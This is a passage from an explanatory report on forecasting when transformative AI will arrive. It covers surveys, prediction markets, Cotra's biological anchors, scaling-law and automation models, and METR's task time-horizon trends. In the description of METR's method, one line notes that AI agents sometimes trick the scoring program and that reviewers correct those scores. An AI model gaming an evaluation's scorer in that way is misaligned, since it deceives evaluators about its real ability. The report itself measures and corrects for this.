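The superforecasters and experts differed most about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each, and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on that and expected physical limits and human intervention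 to prevent the worst outcomes.

The groups had only eight and ten people, so one or two different recruits could have shifted these medians noticeably. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public and combines them. In early December 2026, about 1,900 people had answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and the median was 15 April 2030. In late October the median had been 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. A year before that, it was June 2033. Meanwhile, the date for an easier companion question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), moved only from October to September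 2027.

The Metaculus date is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' median, but it is for a different event. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, sets out the criteria, with a slightly older wording of the third. A single system must be able to do all of these:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
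- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions when equipped with suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt

The system must also be integrated enough to explain what it is doing, which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, its developers credibly state that they have one, or a committee of three votes that it exists.

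None of this involves research. Interview problems are much easier than the work expected of an automated coder, while the model car requires a robot that an automated coder wouldn't need. The question could therefore resolve before or after AI takes over AI research. The 2030 date is useful mainly for showing how the forecast has moved, since the criteria have stayed nearly the same while the median has come three years closer in about fourteen months.

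A real-money market would give people a stronger reason to be careful, but markets work poorly for distant events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if general AI exists by the end of 2050, and it sells for 60 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 80% would expect to gain a third over 24 years, or about 1.2% a year. The same 60 cents in a bond paying 4% would grow to $1.54, so the trader buys the bond instead and the contract's price stays too low.

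Traders also have little incentive to bet on some outcomes. A trader who expects AI to kill everyone in 2035 gains nothing by betting on it, and one who expects AI to make everybody rich has little use for the winnings. Market prices will therefore tend to leave out both opinions, although they are among the most important. Metaculus users don't tie up any money, but they have to wait just as long to learn whether they were right.

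### AI systems as forecasters

During 2026, AI systems caught up with skilled people on standard forecasting questions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced this result on the institute's own benchmark. A separate contest on Metaculus had a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier, the lead was about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

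Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It argues that many of the benchmark's questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are easy to answer from sports databases or climate records. It also suspects that some systems simply copy market prices. The company has an obvious interest in disputing parity, but copying would be a serious problem for long-range forecasts, where there may be no good price to copy.

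Cheap, tireless AI forecasters would be especially useful for conditional questions like the ones in METR's pilot, which ask how one development would change the odds of another. Markets handle these questions badly because they must refund every bet if the condition is not met. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Specialists whom Alexander consulted expect gradual improvement and think the systems still trail the best superforecasters. Causal questions are even harder. If AI research speeds up after a new model appears, the model may have caused the speedup, or the same investment may have paid for both. A conditional forecast alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The institute is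 studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

AI progress may be unusually hard to forecast. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year.

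## Working out how much computing power would be enough

From about 2020 to 2023, the most influential AI timelines came from a calculation rather than a poll. The forecaster estimates how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI and how fast the available amount is growing, then finds the year when there will be enough. Every step still requires judgement, but the questions are smaller, and forecasters can use data to settle some of them within a few years.

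The leading example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything people do in remote jobs, including scientific research. Such a model would be more capable than the automated coder but less capable than top-expert-dominating AI.

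### Six guesses from biology

The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it to estimate how much compute it would take to produce an AI with general intelligence. She made six estimates, called anchors, because what should count as a brain's training is not obvious. All six assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Training takes about as much compute as | Median operations | Weight |
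|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | one brain performs from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized network needs if each training example lasts seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | a network needs if it has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | a brain-sized network needs if each example lasts hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
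| Neural network, long horizon | a brain-sized network needs if each example lasts months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough.

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 in total. That is about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra multiplied the total by a thousand, to 10^27, partly because AI needs far more data than a child. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on roughly a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. If 10^27 operations were enough, some company could probably have trained transformative AI already for $1 billion or less. None had, so Cotra ruled out the smallest amounts,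 which raised the median to 10^28, and gave the anchor little weight.

To estimate how much computation evolution used, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations a second. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 operations. Cotra thought it 90% likely that this much or less would be enough, since engineers already do far better than evolution at some things. By this estimate, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than evolution performed in a second.

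The genome anchor assumes that evolution only had to find a good genome, which holds about 750 million bytes, and that the genome then builds the brain. Cotra doubted that engineers could copy this process soon. Mice have genomes of about the same size, so by the same logic, a network the size of a mouse's brain that could learn a new video game in an hour should have cost about $2 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn that quickly.

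The neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight and need a longer calculation:

1. Artificial networks are probably less efficient than brains, so allow 10^16 operations a second instead of 10^15.
2. A network of 2020 design running at that speed would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
3. Larger networks need more examples to learn from. The trend in language models suggests about 10^13 examples for a network of this size.
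4. Multiply the operations per second by the number of examples and by the seconds of experience in each example.

If each example lasts nine hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the result is 3 × 10^33. (Cotra's median for the medium horizon is ten times higher, because Cotra combined wide probability distributions rather than single best guesses.)

The report's largest uncertainty is the length of an example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length. This is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and might be months for learning to manage a long research project. Most real skills mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. In one simple scheme, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest horizons, the same share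 of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computing power.

### From a requirement to a date

Three trends determine when anyone could afford the training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, set out the assumptions in a 2022 explainer of the report:

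- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years.
- The price of compute halves every two and a half years, and eventually levels off.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Cotra's spending forecast starts at $1 billion in 2025. The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the probability that it requires no more computing power than the biggest spender could buy. This came to 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

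Two years later, Cotra's median had moved to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The main reason was a lower target. Cotra now thought AI would only need to do most of the work in machine learning research, because such an AI could soon develop the remaining capabilities. Programming also gives quick feedback, which makes the shorter horizons more plausible. Much of the ten-year shift therefore came from redefining the event rather than from new evidence about the technology.

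### A worked example

Suppose that 10^36 operations would be enough with 2020 algorithms. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, used about 3 × 10^23, so the gap is 12.5 factors of ten. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap closes in 12.5 years. If it grows fivefold a year, which is 0.7 factors of ten, the gap closes in about 18 years.

The table shows how many years after 2020 the gap closes if the requirement is wrong by three factors of ten in either direction.

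| Operations needed | Tenfold growth a year | Fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 9.5 | 14 |
| 10^36 | 12.5 | 18 |
| 10^39 | 15.5 | 22 |

When growth is fast, a thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only three or four years, so forecasters can be badly wrong about the brain and still get a usable date. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the same error moves the date by seven and a half years. Mistaking tenfold annual growth for fivefold moves it by more than five years.

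If better algorithms account for a threefold improvement each year, they contribute about six of the 12.5 factors of ten, so the final run needs about 10^30 actual operations rather than 10^36. The calculation also assumes steady growth, which shortages of chips and power could interrupt.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues that the more people know about building AGI, the less hardware they need. Predicting the date would take one graph of how that knowledge grows and another of how much hardware each level of knowledge requires, and nobody has either. Biology supplies a single data point, the compute that evolution needed using methods quite unlike an engineer's. Yudkowsky compares forecasters who rely on it to someone who looks for lost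 keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

Yudkowsky also points to the method's record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, and predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to match that speed. Supercomputers reached it, but human-level AI did not arrive. According to a joke known as Platt's law, every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, as a 2020 report with a median of 2050 does.

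Holden Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the anchors are better read as a soft upper limit than as a prediction of how AI will be built. (He had made the same case in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.) He argues that training an enormous network by brute force is one route to transformative AI, and that by the time a company can afford it, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Finding a better method would bring the date forward, so it would not refute the limit. Karnofsky responds to Platt's law by saying that past forecasts do not fit the thirty-year line very well, and that people who used Cotra's report reached quite different estimates, from 15 years or less to his own 40.

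This reply works only if the brute-force route would succeed. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, suspecting that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level one would expect of GPT-4. That guess has held up badly. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that ability has kept rising fairly predictably with compute, and that nothing since 2020 amounts to the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. However, Karnofsky accepts that an upper limit is not much use to someone who already expects AI soon, and says the report gives such people no positive reason to lengthen their timelines.

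### Replacing biology with scaling laws

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a method they called the direct approach, which estimates the requirement without reference to brains. It relies on scaling laws, the regular relationships between the compute used to train a language model and how well the model predicts text.

Even a perfect predictor could not guess every next word, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Scaling laws estimate the lowest error any predictor could reach, and how far above it a model will be after a given amount of training. This gap determines how much the model can write before an ideal judge could tell its writing from a person's. If each word shifts the judge's odds by 1%, the judge needs about 460 words to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the gap were ten times smaller, the judge would need about 4,600 words, the length of a short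 research paper. If no judge can tell a model's whole papers from a good scientist's, the model can presumably do the thinking that goes into them.

If each tenfold increase in compute narrows the gap by only 30%, then keeping the text indistinguishable over a passage ten times as long requires about six and a half more tenfold increases. The forecaster must therefore decide how long the indistinguishable text has to be, and this choice affects the answer much as the choice of horizon does in Cotra's report.

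The result is again an upper limit, since an AI might do excellent research while writing nothing like a person, but the limit applies only to what the text contains. Papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discarded ideas, so a model could learn to imitate papers without learning how to produce their results. The method also measures only prediction, while developers now improve their models considerably through other kinds of training and by letting them reason for longer before they answer.

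### Adding gradual automation

In Cotra's calculation, AI contributes nothing to its own development until it is transformative. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, removed that assumption in a 2023 model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson kept the anchors' method of estimating the compute requirement, as did Epoch AI in a later model called GATE. Both then split research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to all of them.

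Davidson's central estimate for that gap was a factor of 10,000. If full automation needs 10^36 operations, AI could do 20% of the tasks at 10^32. Crossing the gap would take ten years if effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, but automation speeds up the growth. If AI does 20% of the tasks at almost no cost and people move to the rest, the same staff get 1.25 times as much done, or five times as much at 80%, provided nothing else holds them back. They find better algorithms and design better chips sooner, and the prospect of profit attracts more investment. In Davidson's central case, crossing the gap takes about three years.

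Alexander reports that this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Ten years is a large effect for one added mechanism, but the size of the gap is a guess, based partly on comparisons between animals with different brain sizes. Davidson also did not derive companies' investment from the profits they expect, which he acknowledged was a significant weakness.

### Which inputs were wrong

By 2025, forecasters had five years of data to compare with the assumptions. John Crox compared those in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra's report.

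| Growth per year | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column.) Measured in factors of ten, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error. Much of the rest probably comes from companies running their chips for longer on each training run, which neither forecaster had allowed for.

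Cotra had warned that algorithms had received the least attention of any part of the model. The estimate of how fast they improve came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on general ability. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones. Matching a 2012 program was an easy task. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could graph how quickly knowledge reduces the need for hardware, and Cotra's estimate of that rate was wrong.

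The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander notes that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Another possible reason, based on the worked example, is that six guesses spanning thirteen factors of ten are less than thirteen years apart at the measured rate of growth.

Cotra forecast spending well, at least up to 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports forecasts of some of the same quantities by superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra forecast $1 billion for 2025. Companies' actual spending was much closer to Cotra's figure.

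A better treatment of uncertainty might have caught the mistake. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the report used a wide distribution for the computing power required, but single values for the rates of progress in algorithms and prices. The forecast was therefore too confident, and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

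With Crox's corrections, Davidson's model gives a date of around 2030. Faster growth alone brings the date forward only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from lowering the requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, a figure Crox derived from a guess that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Crox admits that the guess is hard to support with evidence, so late 2034 better reflects the measured trends alone.

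### Growth at the end of 2026

The most recent figures cover companies' total computing power rather than single training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute in November 2026 was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how fast the largest training run is growing. They do suggest that Cotra was wrong to expect spending growth to slow after 2025 to a doubling every two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* had already found that the cost of training runs grew roughly threefold a year from 2009 to 2022.

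The stock of chips is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. Training runs can outpace that only for a while, by taking a larger share of the chips or lasting longer. If training compute grew 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold, effective compute would grow about eightfold a year, somewhat less than the earlier figure of 10.7-fold.

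If the 10.7-fold rate has held since 2020, the largest training runs are now equivalent to roughly 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is well past the lifetime anchor's median, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed, so Cotra was right to give that anchor little weight. At that rate, training runs will reach the short-horizon median of 10^31 in about a year. Alexander considers the shortest horizons already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and has not yet transformed the world. But a horizon here is the length of the examples a model learns from, and a model trained on short examples may be able to do long tasks. The next few years will test the short-horizon anchor more directly.

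In the worked example, about half of the 12.5 factors of ten would already be covered, and eightfold growth a year would cover the rest in about seven years. An error of three factors of ten in the requirement now matters more in relative terms, since it would shorten those seven years to three and a half or lengthen them to ten and a half.

Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models now give central estimates in the 2030s, and argue that models this influential should get the adversarial testing that climate models get. Independent testers could check the models' growth rates every year. The amount of computing power required is much harder to test, because nobody can observe it until a training run reaches it. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped estimating it from biology, and instead bases its forecasts on measured coding ability.

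## Extending the trend in how long a task AI can finish

Forecasters most often measure AI coding ability by time horizon, the length of task an AI can finish, which METR introduced in March 2025. The AI Futures Project, whose own model relies on it, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Part of its appeal is that a task length is easier to picture as a target than a number of operations, since most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in a month but nobody knows what 10^36 operations would make possible.

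### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Collect tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check.
2. Pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of two and eight hours make a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.
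3. Run AI agents on the same tasks, six times each. An agent is a model plus software that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct the scores.
4. For each agent, fit a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of any length.
5. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the agent's two time horizons.

The curve is logistic. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a person needs for the task, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

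In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points make *b* about 0.8, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. GPT-5 would succeed about a quarter of the time on an eight-hour task, but its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need a very large number of very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

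### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so the AI's chance on any one task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

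METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or an employee in their first week. An engineer who has worked on the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

The figure also does not apply to other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

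Finally, a task counts as long only if people could not easily divide it among themselves. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

### From one hour to 27

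In its first results, in March 2025, METR estimated that the best model's horizon was about an hour and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons on the revised set. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after moving to METR.

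| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
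| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

How fast the horizon is growing depends on where the trend starts and on which tasks METR uses. It calculated these doubling times in January:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 197-day figure combines old and new estimates. Both columns show growth speeding up. But changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, mainly because GPT-4 did worse on the new set than on the old one and GPT-5 did better. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

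The next major revision came on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest report on what public models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task AI can finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers a program can check.

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slightly longer than the 89 days it had found for models since 2024. The headline horizons rose from 5 hours 20 minutes to 27 hours in a year, which is one doubling every five months. METR's 3.6 months is the better estimate, because the headline horizons come from two different sets of tasks, and a model may well get a shorter horizon on the new set than it would have on the old one. There is no sign in these figures that growth sped up again during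 2026.

### Tests that need judgement

Much of AI research has no answer that a program can check, and it may take a year to tell whether a line of research was worth starting. Kinniment and colleagues therefore also gave models open-ended tasks from AI research. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers, who do this work themselves, scored the designs. In another, models judged philosophical arguments.

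Models did much worse at designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments than at coding and optimisation, where they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models judged the philosophical arguments worse than people did. It also states that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

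Those two findings about evaluation design are consistent only if a design can be competent enough to pass and still not be worth running. On that reading, models have improved a good deal in a year, but METR would still not use one for the job. The grades are hard to extrapolate because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

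METR saw the same pattern when it tested individual Anthropic models. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. By September METR's tests for new models included a set of rated conceptual arguments and Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

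In its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1, but only claimed it for tasks with checkable answers. The main evidence was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. (Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off.)

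### Extending the line from 27 hours

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the number of months until it reaches *T* hours is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(*T*/27). A work-month is about 167 hours, roughly six times 27, so it is 2.6 doublings away. The table starts in November 2026 and uses both the new doubling time and the original seven months.

| Task length for a person | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
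|---|---|---|---|
| A week (40 hours) | 0.6 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| A month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| A year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | autumn 2029 | mid-2032 |

The choice of target has a fairly small effect on the forecast. Setting the horizon needed to replace a researcher at ten years rather than one adds only a year at the faster rate, or two at the slower one. Requiring 80% reliability rather than 50% has a similar effect. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times as long as its 80% horizon, and if that ratio still holds, the stricter requirement makes every date in the 3.6-month column about nine months later.

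The doubling time has a larger effect, which grows as the target task gets longer. For a task that takes a work-year, the estimated date ranges from 2028 to 2030 depending on the doubling time. An intermediate doubling time of five months gives mid-2029.

These dates are for reaching a given time horizon on METR's tasks. Using them to predict when the automated coder or the superhuman AI researcher will arrive requires three more assumptions: that a particular horizon is enough, that the trend continues, and that results on METR's tasks carry over to the work AI companies need done.

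### Which horizon would be enough

Nobody knows which horizon would allow an AI to replace a researcher, and there are decent arguments for both short and long ones.

The argument for requiring only a short task length is that organisations already divide up their work. A researcher may spend a year on a project, but most of that year consists of pieces that take a few days, such as writing a data pipeline, running a comparison, or finding out why a training run crashed. By METR's definition, a year of such pieces is not a year-long task. An AI that could do any week-long piece might do nearly all of the project if a person or another AI planned the pieces and put them together.

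However, the planning could be the hardest part. Choosing what to try next is itself a long task, because a good choice depends on everything the project has shown so far. It also requires the kind of judgement on which the models METR tested did worst. In addition, a horizon compares the AI with a newcomer, whereas a senior researcher who has spent five years on a problem is hard to replace because of that experience.

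Errors also compound. Suppose a project has ten successive steps, and the AI has an 80% chance of getting each one right. If nobody notices mistakes, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time. At 50% a step, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If a test catches each mistake at once, the AI can try again, and either success rate may be good enough. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, makes the related point that users need higher reliability when success is hard to verify and failure is costly. Success is easier to verify in software, which is a reason to expect the automated coder before the superhuman AI researcher. A badly chosen experiment is much harder to catch when its effect is that a trained model scores slightly worse than it should months later.

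The same analysis includes a guess that a horizon of about six months would let AI companies do their research and development twice as fast, and it projected that the trend would reach that horizon in early 2028. A six-month task is 1,000 hours of work, which is 5.2 doublings from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, so the projected date is now mid-2028.

Observations so far have set only a lower limit on the required horizon, which evidently must be longer than about a day. METR judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, although the model did well on nearly every task METR could time. METR refers readers to its later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for a fuller view of Anthropic. That study draws on much more internal information than any horizon estimate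 does.

### Whether the trend will bend

The length of tasks AI can finish has grown faster since 2024, so the trend has not followed a single straight line on a logarithmic chart. The best explanation is probably reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare it with.

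If that explanation is right, the fast growth could be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the training budget, so companies could multiply it several times over without spending much more in total, but they can't do that once it takes up a large share. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027 and return to a doubling time of seven months. Even then, two years at the faster rate would have made horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. The doubling time was 3.6 months in November 2026, so growth has not yet returned to the slower rate.

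Readers of that analysis noticed an earlier reason for doubt. After o3, the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower trend while the 50% horizon kept growing faster, which suggested that noise was inflating the latest 50% figures. Later data support extending the trend better. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% horizon more than seven times as long as GPT-5's, although some of that increase comes from the change of tasks.

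There are also two reasons to expect the line to bend upwards. First, AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the doubling time, and the AI Futures Model combines time horizons with that feedback. Second, an AI that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have no finite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if AI is ever to match people on tasks of every length, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This argument doesn't establish when that would happen, and the bend could come after the horizon has passed any length that matters in practice.

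METR argues that an exponential curve fits the data best. A straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, both fitted much worse. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where the curve would level off. This is a fair reply to people who prefer another curve on principle. But the comparison covered models released up to March 2025, so it provides little evidence about the period when growth was fastest.

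Equal steps on the chart may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 began at the bottom of that easy stretch, so some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was easier to achieve. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily again. The best models have been in that range since early 2025 and have continued to improve quickly, so the easy stretch cannot account for the recent growth.

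### Measuring at the top of the task set

Each new model makes METR's tasks less informative. To tell whether a model's horizon is 12 hours or 40, METR needs plenty of tasks in that range, including some the model fails. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. With so few failures left, the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or thirteen months of progress at the November rate. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

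The timings for the longest tasks are weak too. When METR revised its tasks in January, only 5 of the 31 longest had been timed with people, and the other 26 lengths were estimates, mostly because timing people is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

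*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Taking those failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

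A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which at 3.6 months each moves the dates by only a little over four months. An error that affects all the horizons equally has a limited effect on an extrapolation, but one that grows with the length of the task matters far more because it changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error of that kind. If METR tends to give its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks look shorter than they would for the average professional, and true growth is faster than measured.

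### Clean tasks and real work

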